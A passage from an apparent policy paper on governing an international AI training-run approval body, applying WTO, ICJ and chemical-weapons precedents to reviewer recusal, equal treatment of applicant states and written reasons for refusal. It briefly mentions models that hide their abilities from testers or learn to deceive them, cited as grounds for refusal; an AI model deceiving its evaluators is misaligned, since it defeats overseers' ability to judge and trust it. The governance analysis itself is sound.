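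Removing State B's reviewer does not help if the seat stays empty and the training run still needs three approvals, because a missing vote has the same effect as a refusal. The panel therefore needs reserve members, or an approval threshold that falls when a reviewer is removed.

Balancing the panel works better than leaving the hostile reviewer unopposed. The certain refusal and the certain approval cancel out, and the three neutral reviewers decide by majority. But the error rate is 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a fully neutral panel. Balance also makes a dangerous run more likely to be approved. If neutral reviewers wrongly approve such a run with the same probability of 0.1, a balanced panel also approves it 2.8 per cent of the time. State A's regulator has already approved the run, so seating a State A national gives the same government a second say. There is therefore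 a good argument for excluding nationals of both states.

The assumption that a hostile reviewer always refuses makes little difference. If State B's reviewer refused nine safe runs out of ten, the chance of wrongful denial would be 4.7 per cent.

The reviewers' independence from one another matters far more. A persuasive hostile reviewer might raise the other four reviewers' error rate from 10 to 20 per cent, which would increase the chance of wrongful denial from 5.2 to 18.1 per cent. If the neutral reviewers all rely on one flawed technical assessment, they may make the same mistake. Recusal should therefore cover the people who draft the assessment as well as those who vote.

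Recusal would help against State B, but if any single reviewer can veto a training run, even five honest reviewers would refuse a safe one 41 per cent of the time.

### Which states count as competitors

Almost any country with an AI company might gain a little if the applicant's training run did not go ahead, so the agreement needs a test of which states count as competitors that officials can apply without arguing about each case.

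One option is to count a state as a competitor if a developer there has, in the previous two years, trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power the applicant plans to use. For a planned run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. This test would cover the United States, China and perhaps a few other states. It would miss a state that has no large AI company but sees the applicant's home state as a military threat, or one whose government has invested heavily in a rival developer abroad.

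A second test could be based on export controls. A state that bars sales of advanced chips to State A has publicly declared that it wants to limit State A's computing power, whatever its reasons, so its reviewers should not help decide whether State A's developers may use the computing power they have. Only restrictions imposed by the reviewer's own state should count, because otherwise State A could disqualify any country's reviewers by imposing sanctions on that country. The agency could apply both tests once a year and publish the resulting list of rival states, so that nobody draws it up with a particular application in mind.

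Allies are harder to deal with. A reviewer from State C may vote with State B because their governments cooperate closely, and two hostile votes raise the chance of wrongful denial to 27.1 per cent. A WTO footnote extends the ban to citizens of all member countries when a customs union is a party, but it does not cover military allies. For example, a dispute with the European Union excludes the citizens of its 27 member states.

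Article 31 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice counts several parties "in the same interest" as one party. When Yugoslavia sued NATO members over the 1999 bombing campaign, the bench already included British, Dutch and French judges, so ad hoc judges chosen by other NATO members did not sit for the preliminary objections. The rule stopped the NATO side from adding more judges, but it did not remove the three already on the bench.

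Excluding all of State B's allies would probably go too far. NATO has 32 members, and in a US–China dispute few countries with AI expertise would be unaligned. Posner and de Figueiredo's results also give little reason to think that military alliances predict votes. Allowing at most one reviewer from any bloc that includes a competitor state would exclude fewer qualified reviewers. In the example, this limit keeps the chance of wrongful denial at or below 5.2 per cent even if that reviewer is completely loyal to State B. Someone would still have to define the blocs, which would be difficult because many countries buy weapons from one great power and sell most of their exports to the other.

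### Dual nationals, former employees and the supply of experts

A scientist may hold passports from both State B and State C. For membership of the International Court of Justice, the Court's Statute treats such a person as a national of the state where they ordinarily exercise civil and political rights. That rule is meant to prevent two judges from having the same nationality, so it only needs to assign each person one. For recusal, it is safer to count every nationality, because State B may be able to put pressure on someone who has lived in State C for twenty years, for example through relatives in State B.

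Doing so would unfairly exclude some people, including emigrants who left State B because they opposed its government. The WTO and ICSID rules avoid this problem by letting the parties agree to accept someone who would otherwise be excluded. Here, State A could consent, since it has the most to fear from the reviewer.

A nationality rule also misses many conflicts of interest. A French engineer with unvested shares in State B's leading AI company would pass the WTO test. The ICJ bars judges from cases in which they previously took part in any capacity, but that rule would not exclude an engineer who had worked on a rival model, because that work is not part of the applicant's case. An AI agreement would need to bar reviewers from holding shares in any developer, require them to disclose research funding, and make them wait some years after leaving a developer before serving. The same waiting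 period should apply to the applicant's own former employees.

Each of these exclusions shrinks the supply of experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. They started from the contributor lists for six models, three from American companies with 2,164 contributors and three from Chinese companies with 544. If working for an American or Chinese developer disqualified a reviewer, nobody on those lists could serve while still in that job. A rule based only on nationality would exclude fewer people, because these companies hire from all over the world.

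However, a reviewer does not need to have trained a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, by the same authors' estimate, and universities and national safety institutes employ people who test models without building them. These people may not judge a training plan as well as the engineers who write such plans. If exclusion forces the body to use five neutral reviewers who each err with probability 0.2, they would wrongly refuse a safe run 5.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a panel of four better reviewers and one hostile one. On these numbers, strict recusal helps only if the replacements are nearly as competent as the people they replace.

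The panel can get some of that competence from people who don't vote. The ICJ may appoint assessors, who sit with the judges but have no vote, and it may commission expert opinions. An AI panel could put written questions to engineers in State B about a training method in general, without showing them the application. State A's developer should see the answers and be able to respond. A biased answer can still mislead the panel, but there will be a written record of it.

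### Access to the file

Even a reviewer from State B who votes honestly can learn from the training code and data in an application how State A's developer trains its models, and take that knowledge home. A successful challenge to the reviewer can't prevent this if they have already read the file, so the body has to settle recusal before anyone opens it.

The chemical industry also had secrets to protect, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, as published by the OPCW, has several rules that an AI body could borrow. Staff may request only the information they need for their task, and they see confidential material only if their job requires it. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state's activities. Especially sensitive documents may stay locked up at the inspected facility. Inspection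 reports contain only facts relevant to compliance.

Staff must not disclose secrets even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five more years. Most AI training methods would probably be obsolete by then. Enforcement is the weak point. The Director-General can discipline staff and, after a serious breach, waive their immunity from prosecution, but a former reviewer living in State B would have little to fear if State B's government asked for the secrets. Under the treaty, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so an injured company could not recover its losses from the organisation. Disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach go to a special commission.

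The MIRI draft entitles its two leading members, the United States and China, to see every application. Article X requires the agency to give them everything it receives or generates, and says that the agency "does not filter or withhold information" from them. An American developer could have the Chinese inspector removed from its case, but China would still be entitled to the application.

The rule serves Scher and colleagues' aim of having each government verify compliance for itself, but it conflicts with recusal. State B cannot check that a run is safe without learning something about it, and the most informative details may also be the most valuable. As a compromise, the code could stay at the data centre, where a neutral team would read it, and State B would receive the team's findings, the amount of computing power used and the results of agreed tests. State B would then have to trust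 the team, which it might do more easily if it had helped to choose the team in advance, as under Article X's joint approval of inspectors.

### Challenging a reviewer

Someone has to decide whether a particular reviewer must leave the case. At the ICJ, a judge who sees a "special reason" not to sit tells the President, who can also raise the matter. If they disagree, the full court decides. At the WTO, the Secretariat proposes panellists, and the parties may oppose them only for "compelling reasons". If the parties haven't agreed after 20 days, either side can ask the Director-General to choose the panel, and members learn its composition within ten days. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state reject an inspector without giving reasons, but only well before an inspection.

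An AI agreement could combine these approaches:

1. Each year the agency publishes its pool of reviewers, with their nationalities, employers, funding and shareholdings. Every member state may reject a small fixed number for its own developers' cases without giving reasons.
2. When an application arrives, the agency removes everyone with a disqualifying tie and draws five reviewers and two reserves by lot from the rest.
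3. The developer, its home state and other members have seven days to challenge a reviewer, and must now give reasons.
4. A standing committee decides within another seven days. The challenged reviewer has no say, and a reserve fills any vacant seat.
5. The panel opens the file.

The cap on rejections in the first step prevents State A from removing every strict reviewer. Without a cap, the home state could end up choosing a panel that approves whatever its developers want, which would defeat the purpose of an international key.

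The standard of proof has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is how certain the facts must be, such as whether the reviewer's laboratory receives money from State B. Proof that this is more likely than not should be enough, because funding records are often incomplete and the developer cannot compel State B to produce them. The second is how serious the tie must be. The ICSID Convention sets a strict test, requiring a "manifest lack" of the qualities an arbitrator needs. The arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, require only "justifiable doubts" about impartiality or independence.

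The lower bar suits an AI panel better. Requiring proof of actual hostility would bring back the problem of establishing motive, and wrongly removing an honest reviewer does little harm if an equally competent reserve is ready. However, a record of refusing many applications should not count as a disqualifying tie, because reviewers who wanted to keep their seats would then be under pressure to approve.

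State B could also cause delay by objecting to one neutral reviewer after another. The fixed deadlines and the limit of one round of challenges per state reduce this risk. Even the fourteen days in this procedure would be expensive for a developer with thousands of idle chips, so a state that wasted them in bad faith could reasonably be asked to pay. The Chemical Weapons Convention deters abusive inspection requests in a similar way, by having its Executive Council examine whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost.

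## Equal treatment of applicants from different states

Even after a recusal, State B can influence the remaining reviewers or the criteria. A duty of equal treatment applies to the decisions, so a developer can rely on it without finding out who influenced whom. But the developer needs a decision on a similar application for comparison, which is hard to find because frontier training runs are few and rarely alike.

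### Two duties from trade law

Most-favoured-nation treatment is defined slightly differently for goods and services. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO treaty on goods, applies it to any "advantage, favour, privilege or immunity" that a member gives to another country's products. The services treaty, GATS, bars "less favourable treatment" of foreign services and the companies that supply them. *The Chapeau of the General Exceptions in the WTO GATT and GATS* (Bartels, 2015) compares the two wordings. The GATS version is probably the better model for AI because it protects the company as well as what the company sells.

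Suppose the international body approved a training run from State C in eight weeks and required only monitoring. Most-favoured-nation treatment would then forbid the body to refuse a similar run from State A, take a year to decide on it, or attach conditions that State C's developer did not face.

National treatment is the duty to treat foreigners no worse than one's own nationals. An international body has no developers of its own, but its member governments do. National treatment would stop the Chinese inspectors in the MIRI draft from demanding tests from an American developer that they do not demand from Chinese developers. In the running example, State B could not insist that State A's developer remove all computer code from its training data while letting its own developers train on as much code as they like. This may be the more useful duty against a rival, because any restriction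 State B proposed would also apply to its own companies.

Neither duty helps an applicant much when the body refuses everyone. If State B has no large run planned, it can support a ban on all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. If only one developer, in State A, is ready to train at that scale, it could argue only that the ban is disguised discrimination.

Discrimination is open when a rule treats applicants differently because of the state they come from. Brazil, for example, banned imports of retreaded tyres to combat malaria and dengue fever but exempted tyres from MERCOSUR, the South American trade bloc. Disguised discrimination relies on a criterion that looks neutral. The European Union's ban on seal products had an exception for traditional indigenous hunts. The exception named no country, but the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU had discriminated against Canada and Norway, and even against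 Canada's indigenous hunters.

An AI body could discriminate against State A openly, by requiring a unanimous panel only for applicants from that state, or indirectly, by writing criteria that target a method only State A's developer uses. An uneven effect is a reason to look more closely at the criteria but doesn't prove that anyone aimed them at State A.

### When conditions in two countries differ

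Article XX of GATT lets members depart from the treaty's other rules to protect health, public morals, natural resources and certain other interests. Under its opening clause, known as the chapeau, members may not apply such measures as a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as a disguised restriction on international trade.

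Governments have repeatedly lost under this clause even though their aims were legitimate. Besides the tyre and seal cases, Bartels lists three against the United States. The Appellate Body accepted in principle that US gasoline standards protected clean air, but found that they discriminated unjustifiably against Venezuelan gasoline. It ruled similarly in US–Shrimp on an import ban meant to protect sea turtles. The United States also had moral grounds to prohibit online gambling from Antigua and Barbuda, but lost because it allowed some remote betting on horse races at home. A political denial would probably resemble these cases, with a good safety aim applied unevenly.

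Bartels thinks the clause's requirements are still unclear, and he rejects the Appellate Body's explanation that the clause concerns how a government applies a measure rather than what the measure contains. He proposes that a court instead ask, in order, whether the measure disproportionately burdens some countries' products, whether the conditions relevant to its aim are the same in those countries, and, if they are, whether anything else justifies the difference. He reads "disguised restriction" as an illegitimate restriction hidden behind an apparently legitimate aim. This would at least cover measures that a government adopts for explicitly protectionist reasons, but State B is unlikely to be that explicit about its reasons.

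For AI, a relevant condition would have to affect the risk of the training run. The security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) qualifies, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But security differs between data centres as well as between countries, so the body should inspect the site and not mark down the whole state. The main threat to State A's weights may also be State B's intelligence service, in which case State B could hack State A's laboratory and then cite its poor security as a reason to refuse the run. The body can't ignore the danger of theft, but it can hold every site to the same published standard.

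The international body also has good reason to supervise a run more closely itself if State A's regulator has no power to stop the run halfway, or no staff who can read the training logs. But it should judge regulators by what they can do, not by how closely their laws resemble State B's.

Treating applicants differently is easiest to justify when the reason is that their home state doesn't give inspectors access, because that state can remove the difference by letting them in. The demands for access still have to be equal. If State B shows its developers' code to inspectors only on a screen at the data centre, it should not be able to insist on a copy of the code from State A's developers.

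Military use is the hardest case. Other states may reasonably fear a model trained to plan cyberattacks, even if an accident is unlikely, but military rivalry is also an obvious motive for political denial. If military use counts against one state's training run, it should count equally against any other's. A state might still try to use a security exception to treat some applicants more strictly.

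A relevant difference between applicants justifies extra strictness only in proportion to the added risk. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2015), a ruling on Mexico's challenge to US "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, considered, among other things, whether the certification and tracking rules were "calibrated" to the risks that different fishing methods posed to dolphins in different oceans. Similarly, an AI body might be justified in requiring extra guards or monitoring from an applicant with slightly weaker security, but probably not in refusing approval.

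Bartels would also let governments justify discrimination for reasons unrelated to the measure's aim. An AI agreement might, for instance, give universities in poor countries an easier procedure. The agreement should list any such reasons in advance, because State B could otherwise think of one after the decision.

### The consistency test in food-safety law

The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (SPS) covers food safety and animal and plant health. Article 5.5 requires each member to avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" between the levels of protection it sets in different situations, if those distinctions result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. This test suits an AI body because it compares a government's decisions with one another, and nobody knows how cautious an AI body should be.

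The WTO Appellate Body worked out the test in EC–Hormones (1998), a challenge by the United States and Canada to Europe's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. A complaint succeeds only if it passes every step:

1. The situations are comparable, meaning that they share some element, such as a substance or a health risk.
2. The government has chosen different levels of protection for them.
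3. The difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable.
4. The resulting measure discriminates or is a disguised restriction on trade.

The Appellate Body treats the first two steps as one element. It does not require perfect consistency, since governments often set protection levels ad hoc as new risks appear. An arbitrary difference is a "warning" signal that the measure may be discriminatory, but the complainant must still prove the last step.

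The panel that first heard the hormones case thought it arbitrary that Europe allowed no residue of hormones given to cattle for growth but set no limit on hormones that occur naturally in food. Some natural foods, including eggs and broccoli, contained more hormone than the treated meat. The Appellate Body disagreed with the panel because it saw a fundamental distinction between added and natural hormones. But it found that Europe had no justification for being stricter about growth hormones than about carbadox and olaquindox, two antibacterial feed additives. Europe still won on Article 5.5 because the Appellate Body was not persuaded that the ban was really meant to protect European beef producers. Europe lost the case overall because no proper risk assessment supported the ban.

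Australia failed the same test later in 1998, in a case that Canada brought. It banned fresh, chilled and frozen ocean-caught Pacific salmon to keep out fish diseases, but admitted live ornamental fish and frozen herring for use as bait. In its Australia–Salmon report, the WTO's Appellate Body held that two situations are comparable if they share a risk of even one disease of concern. The evidence suggested that the bait herring and ornamental fish were at least as risky as the salmon.

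To decide whether the ban was a disguised restriction, the Appellate Body looked at several warning signals together. None was conclusive alone. Each has a fairly close equivalent in a decision about a training run:

| Warning signal in Australia–Salmon | Equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary difference in protection | No difference in risk explains why one run got approval and the other did not |
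| A large difference, between a ban and fairly lenient entry rules | Refusal of one run, and approval of the other with monitoring |
| No proper risk assessment | A list of things that could go wrong, with no estimate of how likely they are |
| A draft report favourable to imports, then an unexplained change in the final report | A technical assessment that changes from "approve" to "refuse" without new evidence |
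| Strict rules for imported salmon, but no comparable controls on salmon moving within Australia | State B's developers freely use the method that its officials object to in State A |

An AI body should be cautious about adopting the third signal. Australia's report examined 24 diseases, but the Appellate Body wanted it to evaluate their likelihood and would not accept uncertainty as an excuse. Veterinary scientists can often estimate how likely a known disease is to spread, but nobody can yet estimate with the same confidence how likely an untrained model is to help attackers. If every refusal needed such an estimate, the AI body might rarely be able to refuse. A missing estimate should therefore count as evidence of a political motive only if the same reviewers produced one for other applicants.

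### Two applications compared

In March, the international body approves a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in State C, with monitoring. In September, it refuses a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in State A because the model might help people write malicious code. Both developers use the same training method and similar data.

The applications are comparable because they share at least one risk, malicious code. The levels of protection clearly differ. State A's run is a third larger, which might justify more monitoring but hardly a refusal, unless the published criteria set a limit between the two sizes. If nothing else separates the applications, the difference in protection is arbitrary. State A's developer would then look for the warning signals. It might find that the technical staff had recommended approval in August, that the final assessment recommended refusal without citing anything new, and that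 State B's developers train on the same kind of code.

Small changes to the facts could change the answer. If researchers found in June that this training method teaches models to hide their abilities from testers, the body would have an honest reason to be stricter in September. But it should also reopen State C's case, and not doing so would be suspicious. If State C's data centre is much more secure, the body should explain why it did not let State A's developer improve its security and try again.

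Success on this test should not entitle State A's developer to approval. The body may have been wrong to approve State C's run, and such an entitlement would then require it to repeat the mistake. A better remedy is a new decision in which reviewers either treat the two runs alike or identify the difference in risk. Reviewers could treat the runs alike by imposing tighter limits on State C's model, which would satisfy the principle of equal treatment but do little for State A's developer.

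The comparison is weakest for the largest runs, which rivals probably most want to stop. If State A's developer proposes the first run of 10²⁷ FLOP, there is no similar application to compare it with, so a refusal can't count as worse treatment. The salmon ruling helps partly, because two cases need to share only one risk to be comparable. The developer could compare the body's data-centre security demands, or the number of rounds of questions it asked, with those for smaller runs. It could not show that the new model would be no more capable than earlier ones, because nobody would yet know how capable it would be.

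### How much refusal rates can show

If single comparisons are inconclusive, State A might try to show a pattern. Suppose the body has refused six of ten applications from State A's developers and two of ten from State B's. The refusal rate for State A is three times as high.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the chance of a gap at least this large if nationality made no difference. It distributes the eight refusals at random among the twenty applications. Each state would receive six or more refusals about 8.5 per cent of the time. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.17, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

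At the same refusal rates, the p-value would still be 0.06 with fifteen applications from each state and would fall to 0.02 with twenty. If each state submits only two frontier runs a year, reaching twenty would take a decade.

The body could not present the result as proof of its fairness either. If it really did refuse 60 per cent of State A's applications and 20 per cent of State B's, a test on ten applications from each state would find no significant difference about three-quarters of the time, despite the very large bias.

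More data would still leave the problem that one state's developers may propose riskier runs. The table below has the same totals as the example, but the body treats both states identically within each risk class:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk runs refused | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Low-risk runs refused | 0 of 1 | 0 of 7 |
| All runs refused | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A hostile body could produce this table by labelling most of State A's runs high-risk, so the labels have to come from criteria that the body published before it saw the applications.

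### A register of decisions

State A's developer can only make these comparisons if it knows how the body treated other applicants. The body could keep a register with a short standard entry for every application, giving the planned FLOP, the type of training method, the security level and the access offered to inspectors. The entry would also record the number of information requests, how many days the applicant waited, any conditions and the result. The training code and data would stay in the confidential file.

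A register would make delay easier to see. The refusal rates in the example count an approval as a success for the applicant even if it took a year, but the register would show that State A's developers waited 300 days and everyone else waited 60.

It would also help developers find close matches. Suppose a neutral official pairs each application from State A with the most similar one from another state, and in six pairs the body approves one application and denies the other. If the body treated applicants evenly, each of those six differences would be equally likely to favour State A's applicant or the other one, and the chance that all six would favour the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. Six good pairs could therefore provide stronger evidence than the twenty unmatched applications above. The official should choose the pairs without seeing the results, since anyone who knows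 them could choose pairs that create a pattern.

Even one well-matched pair of applications may be valuable. In the salmon case, the Appellate Body compared Australia's treatment of salmon with its treatment of a few other kinds of fish and asked for an explanation, without needing a statistical sample of import decisions. An AI body's founding treaty could require it to do the same whenever an applicant identifies a similar run in the register that fared better.

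If the body published the entries immediately, competitors would learn what the applicant planned to train. The body could delay publication until training had finished or the applicant had withdrawn, and let an appeal panel see the entries earlier.

### The dispute over most-favoured-nation treatment

The principle is under unusual pressure in trade law itself. At a WTO meeting in October 2025, the United States and a few other countries attacked the claim that 72 per cent of trade takes place on most-favoured-nation terms. They called the figure "myopic", and the WTO's director-general strongly objected, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group.

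In December 2025, the United States' *On WTO Reform* (2025) went further, calling the principle "unsuitable for this era" because countries' economic systems had diverged when negotiators had expected them to converge. It argued that countries must be able to treat trading partners differently. Three days later, a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025) objected that Congress had written these principles into US law and that a paper submitted without consulting Congress did not change the US position.

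Not all the replies in 2026 were clearly for or against the most-favoured-nation (MFN) principle. South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026) lists, among others, a paper from the European Union in January and one from Paraguay in February. The EU wanted members to reconsider the principle's role and its link to reciprocity and market openness. Business Recorder's *WTO chief urges members to discuss core MFN rule as reform debate* (2026) reports that in February the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, also urged members to discuss it. According to Third World Network, many members still counted it among the WTO's core principles in August.

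The US position had not softened by October. After a meeting of G20 trade ministers in Milwaukee, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the rule would require the United States to treat Britain and China the same (IANS's *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO* (2026)). The WTO (2026) described a reform session on 23 October as a shift towards more substantive discussion, but Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) suggested that members were keeping the talks going until politics allowed real progress. Members are aiming for some kind of outcome at their 2028 ministerial conference, and the duty remains in force until they agree to change it.

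Most of the American complaint about most-favoured-nation treatment concerns tariffs and trade deficits, which have nothing to do with whether a training run is safe. American developers would also benefit from equal treatment if China could help block their runs. But a government that has spent a year attacking most-favoured-nation treatment may not want to sign an AI agreement that uses the term.

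An older, conditional form of the principle might be easier for Washington to accept. *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States' follow-up paper from March, traces this form to a 1778 treaty with France. If the United States gave a third country a privilege in return for a concession, France could claim the privilege only by making the same concession. The United States switched to unconditional treatment in 1923.

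For AI, developers might get faster reviews if their state gave inspectors continuous access, and any other state could get the same for its developers by offering that access. This would be reasonable because access lets the body check the risk. If a faster review instead required a trade concession or a large order for State B's chips, the condition would itself be a way to exploit the approval power.

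The March paper also proposes that WTO members who report their trade measures should get better treatment than those who do not. A member that fails to report would first have a chance to correct this, and any response by other members would have to be proportionate to the harm. When a state's security or access falls short, an AI body could likewise tell the developer what is missing and give it time to fix the problem before imposing stricter terms.

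## Written reasons and deadlines for a decision

A developer can only fix a weakness in its application if the reviewers say what the weakness is. Suppose they refuse State A's training run and write that too many employees can reach the servers, so a thief could easily copy the model's weights. The developer can then restrict access and apply again. If the rules also bar objections that the reviewers could have raised the first time, they can't refuse the second application because of unchanged training data.

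Written reasons also help officials and appeal panels. An official looking for comparable cases can check whether State C's data centre gave as many employees access to its servers. An appeal panel can test the stated ground against the evidence. Without written reasons, the panel would have to guess the ground or re-examine the whole application.

### Can officials simply write a pretext?

The usual objection to requiring written reasons is that any competent official can write a technical pretext, and nearly every large application has some real flaw to cite. More paperwork might not have helped the allies at CoCom, who often could not follow the American military arguments.

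But State B's reviewer still has to choose a ground for denial. Weak security is a poor choice, because inspectors can check it and the developer can probably fix it in a few weeks. A claim that the model could learn to deceive its testers might work better, because it is hard to disprove before training, but it would apply equally to State C's run, and to State B's own developers if they use the same method. A good pretext has to be hard to disprove, hard to fix and specific to State A's developer. Such grounds exist, especially for the first run of a new size, but they are much rarer than flaws in general.

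A reviewer could also delay a training run by raising known flaws one at a time. If each repair led to another 90-day review, four flaws would hold up the run for nearly a year. The ban on late objections prevents this, with an exception for new evidence, since researchers may discover a real danger after the first refusal.

If the written reasons reveal exactly which test a model failed, the developer can train its next model to pass that test without making it any safer. Reviewers should therefore name the ability they tested and give the score, but keep the test questions secret.

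### How the United States certified foreign shrimp fisheries

Shrimp trawlers also catch sea turtles, which drown in the nets. US rules that took full effect in 1990 required American trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let the turtles escape. Section 609, a 1989 law, banned imports of shrimp caught with technology that might harm turtles, unless the State Department certified the exporting country each year. The ban originally covered the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, but the department extended it worldwide in 1996 after a US court ruling. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

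A country could get certified by showing that its shrimp fishing did not threaten turtles, for example because none of the protected species lived in its waters. Otherwise it needed a turtle protection programme comparable to the American one, with credible enforcement. The WTO Appellate Body found in 1998 that, in practice, officials only checked whether the country required excluder devices, with very few exceptions. They even kept out shrimp caught with the devices in an uncertified country's waters.

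Applicant countries could send documents, and US officials usually visited those that relied on a protection programme. But no country had a formal chance to answer arguments against it before the decision. The department published a list of certified countries, and rejected countries, including Australia, Pakistan and Tunisia, learned the result by not finding their names there. Officials gave no written reasons, and nobody could appeal.

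The Appellate Body called the certification process "singularly informal and casual". Exporting countries had no way to tell whether officials were applying the guidelines fairly. It reasoned that a government relying on an exception to its trade duties must observe due process rigorously. It also cited Article X:3 of GATT, which requires governments to administer trade rules in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way and to provide for prompt review of customs decisions. It concluded that the process, together with the rigid demand for an American-style programme, amounted to arbitrary discrimination.

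The successful countries had not received reasons either, so the procedure was formally the same for everyone. The Appellate Body still saw discrimination, because the rejected countries had lost market access without basic fairness. On this approach, State A's developer could complain about an unexplained refusal without showing that anyone else got an explanation. It is less clear whether bad procedure would have been enough by itself, since the judges also condemned the rigid standard.

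The judges also found that the United States had discriminated in how long it gave countries to comply. Fourteen countries in the Caribbean region had three years to introduce the devices, while all others had four months. The United States replied that the technology had improved in the meantime, but this did not persuade the judges, because governments still needed time to pass rules and equip hundreds or thousands of boats. Equal treatment by an AI body would likewise include the time it gives developers to fix a flaw.

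### What the United States changed

Congress left Section 609 as it was. The changes came in the U.S. Department of State's *Revised Guidelines for the Implementation of Section 609 of Public Law 101-162* (1999), which set out this annual timetable:

1. A government without certification applies before 1 September.
2. By 1 March, US officials try to visit the country. They end the visit by discussing any deficiencies with its government.
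3. By 15 March, the department writes to each country that does not appear to qualify, with its reasons and the steps the country could take.
4. The country has until 15 April to send more information and can ask for a meeting.
5. By 1 May, the department decides. It notifies every applicant in writing, and again gives reasons and possible remedies if it refuses.

A rejected country could ask for reconsideration at any time. If a new visit showed that it had fixed the problem, the department would certify it immediately. The guidelines also let countries qualify without excluder devices if they showed that their own programmes protected turtles comparably well.

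Parts of the standard remained vague. When a commenter asked how long a scientific study had to last, the U.S. Department of State said it depended on the question being studied, but offered to comment on study designs in advance. An AI body could do the same for safety tests, so that a developer doesn't spend two months on an evaluation that reviewers then reject as too small.

Malaysia complained again in 2000, arguing that the United States should have lifted the ban. In June 2001, a WTO compliance panel found that the new guidelines had fixed each of the procedural faults. US courts could also review a refusal. The panel had little evidence of how the procedure worked in practice, partly because Malaysia had never applied, and it concluded only that "due process appears to have been respected so far".

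The examples it did have were encouraging. Australia showed that turtles were extremely rare in the Spencer Gulf fishery, and the United States exempted shrimp caught there. Pakistan won certification by combining excluder devices with a ban on some trawling. Both were among the countries that had earlier received no notice of their rejection. Explanations may have helped them, but the United States had also loosened its standard, so the better procedure doesn't fully explain their success.

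The WTO Appellate Body upheld the result in October 2001. It held that requiring a programme "comparable in effectiveness" gave exporting countries enough flexibility to suit their own conditions, whereas the old requirement of essentially the same programme had not. The approval depended on the United States continuing its serious efforts to negotiate a turtle agreement. Malaysia's appeal mostly concerned negotiation and flexibility, so the judges had little reason to examine the new procedure closely.

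The normal timetable takes eight months, which is far too long for a developer with idle chips. But the department also wrote a special timetable for 1999 that fitted the visit, preliminary notice, reply and decision into the 96 days from 1 September to 6 December. An AI body should be able to act as quickly.

### What adequate reasons contain

Food-safety law has the most developed test of whether reasons support a decision. Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires members to base their measures on a risk assessment. In the hormones case, the Appellate Body held that this requires a "rational relationship" between the two, meaning that the assessment must reasonably support the measure. Europe had general studies indicating that the hormones could cause cancer, but they did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. Similarly, research showing that language models can write malicious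 code would not justify refusing State A's run unless evidence connected it to that run.

Under the test, a government may rely on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. AI reviewers should have the same freedom, given how much experts disagree about what larger models will do.

An AI agreement should reject one part of the hormones ruling. The panel that first heard the case required proof that European officials took a risk assessment into account when they adopted the ban. The Appellate Body found no such requirement in the treaty, so a government can defend a measure with a study its officials never read. Under that rule, State B's reviewer could refuse approval first and look for scientific support later. The AI body should have to defend each refusal on the grounds it gave at the time.

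In December 2021, 67 WTO members concluded a Reference Paper on Services Domestic Regulation, which adds some practical duties for regulators that license services. They should tell applicants when an application is incomplete and let them supply what is missing. If they reject an application, they should give the reasons and explain how to resubmit it. Many of these duties apply only as far as practicable or possible, and regulators may wait for the applicant to ask for the reasons. That leniency makes sense for a small licensing office with thousands of files, but a body that reviews a few frontier training runs a year could give full reasons every time.

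Suppose now that State A's planned run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP really is riskier than State C's approved run of 3 × 10²⁵. A good refusal might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The panel refuses permission for this run under criterion 7, which concerns models that can break into computer systems without human help. It has no other objection. The developer trained three trial models with the planned method and data, using 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. They broke into 4, 11 and 18 per cent of our test systems. If the success rate keeps rising by seven percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power, the full model will break into about 29 per cent. We think the true figure lies between 22 and 36 per cent. Criterion 7 sets a limit of 25 per cent at the developer's current level of security, and we compared our central estimate with that limit, as in all earlier cases. In March,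 we approved a run in State C that used the same method. Our central estimate for that model was 17 per cent, because its developer had removed examples of attack code from the training data. The developer can remove similar examples and repeat the largest trial, or reduce the run to 10²⁵ FLOP. We will decide on a new application within 30 days and will consider only criterion 7 unless new evidence emerges.

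The developer can dispute almost every line. Three trial models are a weak basis for a forecast, and the trend may flatten or steepen. State B's reviewer could also have picked test systems that were unusually easy to break into. But the developer knows which claims to contest, and an appeal panel can redo the calculation.

Even without a forecast, reviewers could refuse approval if a trial model hid its abilities during testing, as long as they described what they saw and had treated other developers the same way.

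Compare this refusal:

> After reviewing all the material, the panel is not satisfied that the applicant has addressed the risk of malicious use. It considers the run premature in the current security environment. The applicant may apply again when conditions improve.

The panel could have sent this to any developer, including State C's in March. It gives no facts about the run, so the developer has nothing to rebut. It also doesn't specify which conditions must improve, and "the current security environment" could easily mean relations between State A and State B.

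If reviewers refuse a training run without giving proper reasons, it would be safer to keep the run on hold than to void the refusal, since voiding it could let a dangerous run start because of a badly written letter. The reviewers would have perhaps seven days to supply proper reasons, after which the case would go to appeal. Some reasons will have to stay secret for security, and those need a separate procedure.

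### The European moratorium on genetically modified crops

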